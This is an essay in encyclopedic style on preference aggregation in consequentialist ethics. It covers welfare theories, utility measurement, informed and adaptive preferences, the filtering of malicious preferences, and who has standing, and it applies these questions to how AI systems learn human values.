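# Preference Aggregation in Consequentialist Ethics and the Values of AI

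## What does it mean to define the best world by what people prefer?

Consequentialism is a family of ethical theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The best-known is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who measured consequences by pleasure and pain. Many later consequentialists measure them by preferences instead, so one world is better than another if it gives people more of what they prefer. Since people want different things, this view requires preference aggregation, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking of worlds. Philosophers and economists have worked on this problem for more than two centuries, and it has lately become a practical one for people who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human judgements.

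A consequentialist theory combines a theory of value, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, with a rule that connects the ranking to action. The simplest such rule, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Plain Consequentialism, is that the right act is the available act with the best overall consequences. This rule doesn't specify what makes consequences good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Only the theory's account of value is absurd, and it still counts as consequentialist because it makes rightness depend only on consequences.

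Two people could also agree on every comparison between worlds and still disagree about what to do. One might demand the best available outcome while the other accepts any outcome that is good enough, or one might judge acts by their actual results and the other by the results the agent could foresee. The same encyclopedia entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. A preference-based consequentialist has to give up only the claim that nothing but pleasure and pain has value, and may keep or drop the other ten. So someone can reject preferences as the measure of value without rejecting consequentialism, or reject maximising without rejecting the preference account.

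### Pleasure, preference and lists of goods

Hedonists hold that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad. Preference theorists hold that what is good for a person is for the world to be as she prefers. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for anyone who has them, whether or not she wants them. Most of their lists also include pleasure.

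In everyday cases the three accounts mostly agree, because people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a case in which they disagree. An experience machine can give a person any experiences she likes. While she floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or spending an evening with friends, and she cannot tell this from the real thing. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

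Suppose two people receive the offer. Ana wants to have actual friends and to have actually written the novel. Ben understands exactly what the machine is and wants it anyway. A hedonist should tell both of them to plug in, since both would feel better. On the preference account Ben should plug in and Ana should not, because the machine would leave her with a false belief that she had got what she wanted. An objective-list theorist will probably advise both to stay out, since both would lose real friendship and real achievement, and the fact that Ben does not mind the loss does not cancel it. (Probably, because a list with pleasure on it could in principle favour the machine if the gain in pleasure were large enough.)

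Ana's case also shows what "satisfaction" means here. A preference is satisfied if the world is the way the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels. A parent who wants her child to be safe has what she wants if the child is safe, even if she is miserable because she has wrongly heard that the child is dead.

Many philosophers think the experience machine refutes hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a list by Weijers (2014) of twenty-eight scholars who treat it as a successful refutation. Some hedonists reply that pleasure counts only when it is taken in something real, so a mother's pleasure in her daughter's good grades requires actual good grades, which the machine cannot supply. Others suspect status quo bias, since people are much more willing to stay in the machine when asked to imagine that they are already inside it. This second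 reply also raises a problem for the preference account. If people's preferences depend on where they imagine starting, the account gives no settled verdict on the machine until someone decides which of those preferences to use. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions on different grounds the common view that the case defeats hedonism but leaves desire-based theories unharmed. The case is more useful for seeing what each account commits its holder to than for choosing between them.

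The preference account is attractive because it leaves the question of what makes a life go well to the person living it. But people want some strange things, and they want others by mistake. A person may prefer to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is beer when it is acid. Few philosophers now defend the view that satisfying just any preference is good for someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Most defenders of the account restrict it in some way.

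### From preferences to numbers

A person prefers A to B if, all things considered, she would rather have A than B. For example, a smoker may expect to enjoy the next cigarette and still prefer, all things considered, not to have it. Preference is also comparative, unlike wanting or liking, so someone can prefer one of two outcomes while disliking both.

Economists have sometimes tried to define preference without referring to a mental attitude. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining it by choice alone, so that to prefer A is to pick it. Most philosophers treat preferences as judgements that explain choices. On that view, a choice is evidence of a preference, but it can be misleading. The distinction becomes important when someone builds a system whose only input is what people clicked on.

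A person's preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she considers an improvement. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to exchange B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

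Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that she must, and ranking whole worlds will involve many such comparisons. Utility theory mostly assumes that preferences are complete.

If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number so that a more preferred option gets a higher one. Such an assignment is a utility function. In older utilitarian and economic writing, "utility" meant pleasure or what produces it. In its modern sense it measures preference, so a person's most preferred world gets the highest number even if she would be unhappy in it.

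A utility function built only from a ranking represents the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. The numbers 1, 2, 3 represent a ranking of three options exactly as well as 1, 2, 100, so it makes no sense to average them. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. An even chance between the options in the first pair averages 3, and in the second pair 2.5, so the first looks better. But raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four options unchanged and lifts the second average to 5, so now the second looks better. This is a serious problem for a theory that adds or averages utilities over many people.

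Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get more out of preferences, which was to ask about gambles. The encyclopedia's example is a choice of holiday. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how far up Bangkok lies between the other two, offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The lottery's expected utility, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its chance and then added up, is

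1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4,

and since she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 too.

The 0 and the 1 were free choices. Had Amsterdam started at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same answer about the lottery would have put Bangkok at 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Every number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one:

| Option | Utility *u* | Utility *u′* = 4*u* + 1 |
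|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff | 1/2 | 3 |
| Bangkok | 3/4 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |

Both columns rank the options, including gambles, in the same order, and so does any column made by multiplying one of them by a positive number and adding a constant. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but if today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's on one scale, it was also twice yesterday's on the other. In any of these columns, the holidaymaker's step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times her step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But there is no fact that she likes Bangkok four times as much as Amsterdam, although the right-hand column might suggest it.

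Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses between gambles as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences determine that function except for its zero and its unit. *VNM Theorem*, an entry by abramdemski on the web forum LessWrong, lists four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. The third, continuity, guarantees that some odds exist at which the person is indifferent, as in the Bangkok case. The fourth, independence, requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble containing A to an otherwise identical gamble containing B.

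The leftover freedom is harmless for one person but causes problems when we combine the utilities of two. Another traveller could answer every question about the three cities identically, and so have an identical table, even though her options run from bad to slightly less bad while the first traveller's run from torment to a dream come true. Neither table would show the difference. Suppose we add the two travellers' utilities to see which plan is best overall. Multiplying one traveller's column by a hundred is legitimate when we consider her alone, but in the sum it lets her preferences decide the result. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights.

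### Why a machine makes the question pressing

People can work with a vague goal. A legislature can write "the public interest" into a statute and leave judges, officials and later legislatures to work out what it means as cases come up. A system that optimises, by searching for whatever action scores highest on some measure, can't leave its target open in this way. It acts on the target that its training has fixed, including the parts nobody thought about. Developers can retrain the system, and training may fail to instil the target they had in mind. But while the system runs, it pursues a specific target, and if that target is meant to be "what people prefer", somebody has already decided what the phrase covers.

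Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides those decisions into three: *standing* (whose views to include), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are), and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Baum's example of a self-driving car choosing a cruising speed raises all three. Driving faster suits the occupants, but driving slower is better for nearly everyone else, and Baum cites an estimate from Mersky and Samaras (2016) that the way a car is programmed changes its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If the car learns only from its occupants, the other people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. If one occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will learn different things from recording her driving and from asking her how people ought to drive. And if three people with standing want to go 50, 60 and 100 kilometres an hour, the average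 is 70 and the median is 60, but there is no special reason to treat either as what the three of them want.

Baum argues that people cannot settle these questions by voting on who should vote, because someone has to set up the first vote. Women in the United States, for example, gained the franchise when an electorate of men granted it. For the same reason, he says, designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". He concludes that the case for building AI on society's aggregate views is weaker than it looks, because there are many such aggregates and designers must choose among them on ethical grounds. The argument does show that designers cannot avoid ethics by polling. It gives much less support to the alternative, in which designers install a moral view of their own choosing. Baum grants that they would then face some of the same questions, such as whether future generations count.

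### Combining people and combining theories

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish two other kinds of aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They discuss a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child but is also a historical document in the public domain. *Moral aggregation* is weighing those considerations against each other. *Social aggregation* is asking many people what the system should do and combining their answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation cannot replace moral aggregation and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight, because choosing whom to ask and how to combine their answers is itself a moral choice.

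A preference consequentialist can accept most of this. Her moral commitment is explicit: she holds that satisfied preferences are what make a world good. On her view, weighing one person's gain against another's is both moral and social aggregation. But she cannot claim that her commitment determines which rule to use for combining people's preferences.

The remaining kind of aggregation concerns moral uncertainty, where an agent does not know which moral theory is true. Baum and Slavkovik model it as an expected value, scoring each option under each theory, weighting the scores by the agent's confidence in the theory, and adding them. Suppose someone is 70% confident in hedonism and 30% in the preference account, and is deciding whether to plug into the experience machine. Plugging in scores 10 under hedonism and 2 under the preference account, while staying out scores 6 and 9. The totals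 are 7.6 for plugging in and 6.9 for staying out, so she plugs in. Doubling both of the preference account's scores does not change its ranking, but the totals become 8.2 and 9.6, so she stays out. The result depends on an arbitrary unit, the same problem that arises between travellers. Moral uncertainty can arise for someone alone on an island, whereas preference aggregation becomes a problem once a second person wants something else, even for an agent who is certain that the preference account is correct.

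## Which of a person's preferences should count?

Combining many people's preferences requires deciding which of each person's preferences to count, because one person's preferences often conflict. A person may choose one thing but say she wants another, and she might want a third if she knew more. Defenders of the preference account have tended to retreat from counting choices to counting stated preferences, and then to counting what a person would want if she were better informed.

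### From choices to informed preferences

Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from what people choose. Economists like them because choices, unlike wishes, are observable. But some behaviour is a poor guide to what the person wants. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi mentions neurotics who wash their hands many times a day for no obvious reason. Judging only by their behaviour, an observer would infer an intense preference for clean hands. Harsanyi thinks they are giving in to a compulsion, against what they really prefer. Collecting more data on choices doesn't solve the problem, because an observer needs some idea of which choices are mistakes before she can infer preferences from them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that people's behaviour is also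 compatible with the hypothesis that they are systematically trying to get what they least want, and that favouring simpler hypotheses is not enough to rule this out.

Asking people helps with compulsions, since the hand-washer may well say that she wishes she could stop. It does not help when the person has the facts wrong. In Harsanyi's example, Ron needs medicine A for his pneumonia, but he thinks the best treatment is medicine B, which is useless against his kind of pneumonia. He will ask for B, and he will take it even if A is also within reach. Asking can also mislead because people tell others, and eventually themselves, that they like whatever is fashionable.

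Harsanyi therefore defines a person's utility by her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A. In the earlier *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi called these "true preferences" and added that the person must reason with the greatest possible care and be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He wanted to keep what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. When we tell Ron he is making a mistake, we mean by his own standards, since he wants to get well.

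Informed preferences are hypothetical, so nobody can observe them. Harsanyi suggests inferring them from a person's actual preferences (Ron wants to recover) and from what knowledgeable people in general want. He also admits that the person inferring them must rely on her own best information. Two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will therefore disagree about what an informed Ron would want.

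Richard Brandt proposed a different test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly imagines the likely consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied, and the desire counts as rational if it survives this process. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might survive even though the addict has concluded he would be much better off without it. Harsanyi sees no reason for the addict to defer to the test rather than to his own judgement.

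A simple informed-preference test also goes wrong because information can change the person who receives it. A tourist lost in Venice would benefit from a map, but a tourist who knew everything about Venice would not want one. Harsanyi discusses James Griffin's example of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. If we serve him caviar now because his trained self would enjoy it, he will not enjoy it. Harsanyi responds by describing the options more fully, so that the man's informed preference is for eating caviar with a trained palate but not with an untrained one.

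Peter Railton instead asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. On this view, as Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. For example, a lost tourist's fully informed self would want the tourist to want a map.

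Shemmer objects to this version too, because the adviser cannot want people to have irrational desires. Suppose the adviser knows which of a thousand identical trees has gold under it. It would be irrational for the actual person to want to dig under that tree in particular, because she has no evidence that the gold is there. So what the adviser can reasonably want for her depends on what information the adviser could reliably pass on. If the adviser can't pass on the location, Railton's formula leaves out something that would plainly do her good.

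### Could anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To choose between lives, an adviser has to know what each would be like from the inside. Suppose one option is the life of a monk who has never known anything but his monastery. If the adviser lives through all the candidate lives in turn, she arrives at the monastery with memories of cities and marriages, so she doesn't experience it as a man who has known nothing else would. She could instead live each life with amnesia about the others and recover all her memories at the end, but then her verdicts, each formed within a different life, may contradict one another. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that the limitations this account idealises away help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

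Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. Her first objection is based on the view that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who fully understands how a tactless woman's frankness hurts her friends must be able to empathise with them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, and it is unclear why she should defer to them. Her second objection is close to Sobel's. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference for either.

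Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for the view that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless she can care about it, and concludes that none succeeds. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's related objection that the account identifies a person with her current motivations and so can't address what kind of person she should become. He replies that a person's motivations include her ideals. On his view, a tactless woman who would like to be kinder already has a reason to listen to the adviser.

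Sobel's argument also requires that the adviser never err, as the pseudonymous writer gwern points out in *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the argument on LessWrong. If an adviser only has to be roughly right, she doesn't need complete knowledge of the monastery. Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati's objections apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but not to one who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing.

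Restricting the information creates a problem. Loeb (1995) argues in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that if only the science of a person's own day is relevant, her good will depend implausibly on when she lives. A feverish patient in 1700 could have known that doctors recommended bleeding, but probably not that bleeding would weaken him.

A defender of the account can avoid this problem by restricting only one sort of information. Sobel and Rosati question whether an adviser could fully know how different lives feel from the inside. An adviser doesn't need that knowledge to know that medicine B is useless, so the account can still give the adviser all the medical facts. It then works reasonably well for choosing between medicines, but much less well for choosing between becoming a monk and becoming a father. It may fail to rank some pairs of lives, which is tolerable for anyone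 who already doubts that a person's preferences must rank every pair of options.

### Remote desires and created desires

Some preferences raise problems even when the person has all her facts right. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If people benefit whenever any of their desires is fulfilled, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

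One remedy, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. He tests it on an exile who cannot contact his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's own life is no worse on this theory. But suppose he tried hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly partly because of how he raised them. Then he has failed in something he strongly wanted to do with his own life, so his life is worse on this theory, even if he never finds out.

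Harsanyi doubts that the theory of individual welfare needs a special rule for remote desires, because he thinks a sensible person gives them such low priority that they barely affect her utility. But the desire in Parfit's example is strong, and it does not seem foolish to care a lot about a dying stranger.

Someone ranking worlds rather than lives could instead count Parfit's desire in favour of the world in which the stranger recovers, without counting the recovery as a benefit to Parfit. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether consequentialists acting on a person's behalf should promote her well-being or something else about her. If they promote everything she wants, they don't need the Success Theory's restriction, but they must then count the desires of busybodies as well as those of sympathetic bystanders.

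Parfit's other case concerns desires that someone creates in order to satisfy them. He proposes to inject you with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes very painful if you wait more than an hour, but you have a lifetime's supply. If we add up fulfilled desires according to their strength, the drug is a great benefit. Suppose the desire not to be an addict counts once, with a strength of 1,000, and each morning's craving has a strength of 10. The two sides are equal after 100 mornings, and after thirty years the fulfilled cravings outweigh the objection by more than a hundred to one.

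Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life, or some part of it considered as a whole. For example, you would prefer not to become an addict, and after becoming one you would still prefer that you hadn't. Global preferences also let him rank fifty excellent years above an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, whereas a theory that sums daily satisfactions would rank the second life higher if it were long enough. He rejects the natural alternative of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have her desire for the agony to stop, and ignoring that desire would imply that the agony isn't bad for her.

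This solution works because the addict regrets the addiction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, concerns a pill that would make a happy person abandon her goals, career and loved ones but leave her more satisfied over her lifetime. Beforehand she may globally prefer not to take it, and afterwards she may be very glad that she did. When preferences reverse like this, Parfit compares what the person would prefer in each alternative and lets the much stronger preference decide, so a sufficiently powerful pill would pass his test. Counting only the preferences she had beforehand would block the pill, but it would also cast doubt on education and on falling in love. (Machines that can change what people want raise the same difficulty.)

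### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Ordinary circumstances also change what people want. Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the point to politics, arguing that people who live in lasting poverty or under oppressive customs may stop wanting what they cannot have. Suppose a village bars girls from school, and one girl grows up with no wish to have gone. If we measure harm by unsatisfied preferences, the ban does not harm her, but it greatly harms a girl who resents it. A government that relied on this measure could improve its record by lowering people's expectations.

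Telling the girl what schooling leads to may help if she doesn't know, but she may know and still not want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when people's preferences adapt to oppressive surroundings, the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them by asking which are better informed. Global preferences don't help either, because her view of her life as a whole has adapted too.

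Discarding every preference that someone formed because her options were limited would discard too much. A man who gives up hope of singing opera and comes to love teaching music has adapted as well, and most people would see nothing wrong with that. A narrower test is whether the preference would survive if the option became available. The fox's preference would fail, since he would presumably eat the grapes if someone handed them down. This test relies only on the person's own preferences, which is an advantage for the preference account. But it doesn't exclude the preference of someone whom long deprivation has changed so thoroughly that she would turn down school even if the village offered it.

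Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should judge how people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. This moves away from the preference account and towards an objective list, and Nussbaum makes the move explicitly. A theorist who keeps to preferences has to accept that the ban does not make the contented girl worse off, or find some reason that does not come from her for disregarding her contentment.

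### Malicious and meddling preferences

Parfit also describes a person who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like a life in which he secretly causes other people as much pain as he can. Milder malice is easy to find. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, such as Joy of Destruction, that researchers use to study people's willingness to make others worse off at a cost to themselves.

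A utilitarian could count malicious preferences and expect the victim's preferences to outweigh them. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart as an opponent of excluding malicious preferences. But with enough spectators, their preferences could outweigh the victim's. If a public torture lowers the victim's utility by 10,000 units and raises the utility of 20,000 spectators by one unit each, it increases total utility.

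Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when they are well informed. He argues that utilitarian obligations rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his other preferences, such as those about food, work and health, still count. Harsanyi does not define exactly which preferences are antisocial. In a footnote he compares his exclusion with the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, notes that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

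Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to the summary in BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, and would ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. Suppose Ann and Bob each want the last seat on a bus with a strength of 10 units, and five of Bob's friends each want him to have it with a strength of 2. The total is 10 for Ann and 20 for Bob, because Bob's interest in the seat is counted once through him and again through his friends.

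Each preference is counted only once in this sum, because the friends' preferences are their own. But Ann's chance of a seat still depends on how many people like her, which seems unfair. The totals would be the same if the five had no tie to Bob but disliked Ann's race. So Dworkin's argument is better understood as a demand for equal consideration than as a claim that some preferences are counted twice.

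Dworkin's rule excludes generous preferences along with hostile ones. A parent's wish that her child recover is external, and so is a free citizen's wish to abolish slavery. Harsanyi's 1992 paper also excludes external preferences from social utility, yet one of his main arguments against hedonism is that people care about others for their own sake. The two positions are consistent, because he can count altruism in an individual's utility and leave it out of the social total. But the social total then omits much of what people care about most.

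External preferences are also hard to separate from personal ones. A man's wish to live on a street without immigrants is a preference about his own surroundings, but it depends on his hostility to them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences based on external ones as a problem separate from political and moral preferences, and from altruistic and antisocial ones.

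Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, calls this sort of clean-up "laundering preferences". Laundering removes a preference before anyone adds the preferences up. A system of rights can protect the same victims by blocking certain results while still counting every preference. In the case of the 20,000 spectators, a right against torture protects the victim, but a consequentialist who counted the spectators' preferences would have to admit that the law had prevented the better outcome. If she launders the preferences first, torture is the worse outcome.

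### Do the filters depend on some other value?

Critics argue that anyone who filters preferences must already have decided on other grounds what is good. This objection is more plausible for some filters than for others.

David Enoch (2005), whom a reader quotes in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, asks why we should correct even uninformed preferences if preferences are what make things good for people. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the watch is meant to track the time. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and there would be no point in checking. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, suggests an answer with the case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available.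 Correcting her belief serves a desire she already has, so this filter doesn't rely on any value outside her own desires.

Harsanyi's exclusion of "spurious" preferences is harder to defend. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics and still prefers the grass, and treats this as a reason to doubt the Success Theory. Harsanyi replies that the more pointless behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. But the man has his facts right, and it is other people who judge his pastime pointless. Parfit notes that Sidgwick considered defining a person's good by informed desire but gave it up. Sidgwick required desires to be in harmony with reason, which assumes that some things are worth desiring and others aren't.

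The exclusion of malice doesn't follow from people's preferences. Most people would presumably say that sadistic preferences shouldn't count, but a preference about how much weight other people's preferences get is itself external, so Dworkin's rule would exclude those answers too. Nor can anyone check whether a society that ignores malice satisfies more preferences overall without first deciding whether frustrated malicious preferences count toward the total.

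So the critics are right about malice, but this weakens the theory only to a limited extent, because it never rested on preferences alone. It also assumes that everyone's preferences matter equally, which is a moral commitment that some people reject. Harsanyi accepts that rational argument can establish only hypothetical imperatives, such as "if you want to act as an impartially sympathetic observer would approve, do this". Someone who starts from that kind of sympathy is applying it when she excludes malicious preferences. But she can no longer present her ranking of worlds as a neutral summary of what people want. If a devout majority wants nobody to work on the sabbath, she will need a moral argument for either counting or excluding that wish.

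### Welfare, all-things-considered and elicited preferences

Some of these disputes arise because people use "preference" to mean different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds. *Welfare preferences* are a person's preferences about outcomes that affect her own welfare, leaving aside the welfare of others. *All-things-considered preferences* are about overall goodness, including her social and moral concerns. *Elicited preferences* are whatever a survey or rating task records. Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery is an all-things-considered preference, and it looks paradoxical only when someone treats it as a welfare preference.

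Their example is a survey asking people whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 say yes, but 45 of those 80 think it would be wrong to offer such a model without the writers' consent, as do the 20 who said no. The elicited preferences favour the model by 80 to 20, while the same people's all-things-considered preferences oppose it by 65 to 35. The survey correctly measures how many people would enjoy the stories, but developers deciding whether to release the model would need to ask a different question, not survey more people.

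The developers could also make the opposite mistake, by asking the broader question and treating the answers as a measure of welfare. They would then count everyone who objects out of sympathy for writers as someone the model would harm, and they would count the writers' loss again for each sympathiser, just as Bob's interest was counted again for each friend. Whether to count external preferences therefore depends on what the total is for. They inflate some people's interests in a sum of welfare, but they are a large part of the answer when the aim is to learn what people think is right.

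## Whose preferences should count?

An aggregation rule that weighs preferences equally can still give very different rankings depending on who has standing, that is, whose preferences it counts. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) briefly describes two tests that democratic theorists have debated. The all-subjected principle holds that people should have a say in decisions that bind them, and the all-affected principle holds that they should have a say in decisions that affect them. When a country decides how much coal to burn, only the all-affected principle would give a say to people on a low-lying island abroad, because the decision affects them but doesn't bind them.

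A preference consequentialist naturally starts from the all-affected principle, which counts everyone a decision affects, because flooding an island frustrates the islanders' preferences whether or not the decision binds them. But decisions also affect future generations, animals and possibly machines, and no electorate has ever included them. Seth Baum discusses such cases one by one in his 2020 paper on social choice.

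### People with cruel aims, and children

When an AI learns society's values, there is a case for excluding people such as serial killers. They might, for example, teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously, and some democracies already take the vote away from convicted criminals. But someone would have to decide whom to exclude. Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness as evidence that ideas about who is mentally unfit have changed dramatically, so today's ideas may be wrong as well.

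Excluding a person also removes preferences that have nothing to do with cruelty. Suppose a town of 100 people is choosing between a clinic and a stadium. Ten have convictions for violence, and all ten want the clinic. Of the other 90, 48 want the stadium and 42 want the clinic. The clinic wins by 52 to 48 if everyone is counted, but loses if the ten are excluded. Dropping only people's malicious preferences, as Harsanyi does, avoids this problem.

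Children are a much larger group, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. The usual reason for denying them a vote is that they cannot yet make reasoned judgements about candidates. But leaving out so many people seems unfair, and it shifts the result. Young people, for example, tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. This difference matters for a chatbot or a security robot that enforces proper behaviour in public, though hardly for a self-driving car.

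The argument about judgement is also a weaker reason to ignore children's preferences than to deny them the vote. A four-year-old who can't assess a candidate can still prefer not to be hungry. If the theory corrects for an adult patient's mistake about which medicine he needs, it can correct for a child's mistakes too.

### Having a vote and having someone who cares

Baum suggests that excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, since parents care a great deal about how their children fare. But a child without standing affects the total only through what other people want for her, so her weight depends on how many people care about her and how much.

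Animals show how insecure this position can be. The case for giving them standing is that many of them can suffer, and some, such as other primates, have cognitive abilities approaching ours. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock in some places. If those robots learn their values only from people, they could continue the abuses of factory farming, or worsen them by replacing farmhands who had some sympathy for the animals. The case against giving animals standing is that there is no obvious cutoff, because sentience seems to fade gradually across the animal kingdom. It is also hard to find out what a cow wants, because it can't tell us and nobody knows what it is like to be one. And people could lose a lot, since robots that took the animals' side might set them free.

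Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to keep 500 hens in cages. Each person prefers cheaper eggs with a strength of 1 unit, and 20 of them also care about the hens, with a strength of 3 units each. If only people have standing, the total is 100 units for the cages and 60 against. If the hens also have standing, and each has a preference of 1 unit for leaving its cage, the total is 100 for and 560 against. If designers give standing only to people and also follow Dworkin in ignoring preferences about what happens to others, the 60 units are excluded and nothing counts against the cages. Dworkin's rule secures equal consideration only for those who already have standing, so anyone who adopts it needs to give standing directly to every being that ought to matter.

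Some proposals for AI deliberately distinguish between who chooses its goals and who benefits from them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) proposes that AI systems support both human and ecological flourishing, while users and communities decide what goals the systems pursue. An ecosystem could therefore benefit without having a say in those goals.

Future generations depend on other people's concern even more than animals do. In 1963, the economist Stephen Marglin treated it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members, which excludes future people. Nobody can ask them what they want, but they will live with the results of today's decisions. There could be an enormous number of them, because the Earth should stay habitable for perhaps a few billion years. If each had a full vote, the living would barely affect the outcome.

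If future people count only through the concern of the living, their weight depends on how much the living care about later events. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured discount rates, the yearly rates at which people mark down future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6% to infinity. At an annual rate of 5%, satisfying a preference a century from now counts less than 1/130 as much as satisfying it today. At −6% it counts nearly 490 times as much, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Having proxies speak for future people would avoid relying on these rates, but someone would have to appoint the proxies and decide how many votes they get.

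### Does creating satisfied preferences make the world better?

Sometimes the decision about whose preferences count determines whether certain beings will ever exist. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of human enhancement technologies. An AI that gave standing only to present humans might therefore prevent "posthumans", people radically altered by technology, from ever existing. Baum suggests that if posthumans had standing, their desire to come into existence could balance the human desire to stay human. But if they never exist, they have no desires to weigh. A supporter of posthumans would have to argue instead that a world is better if it contains more beings who get what they want.

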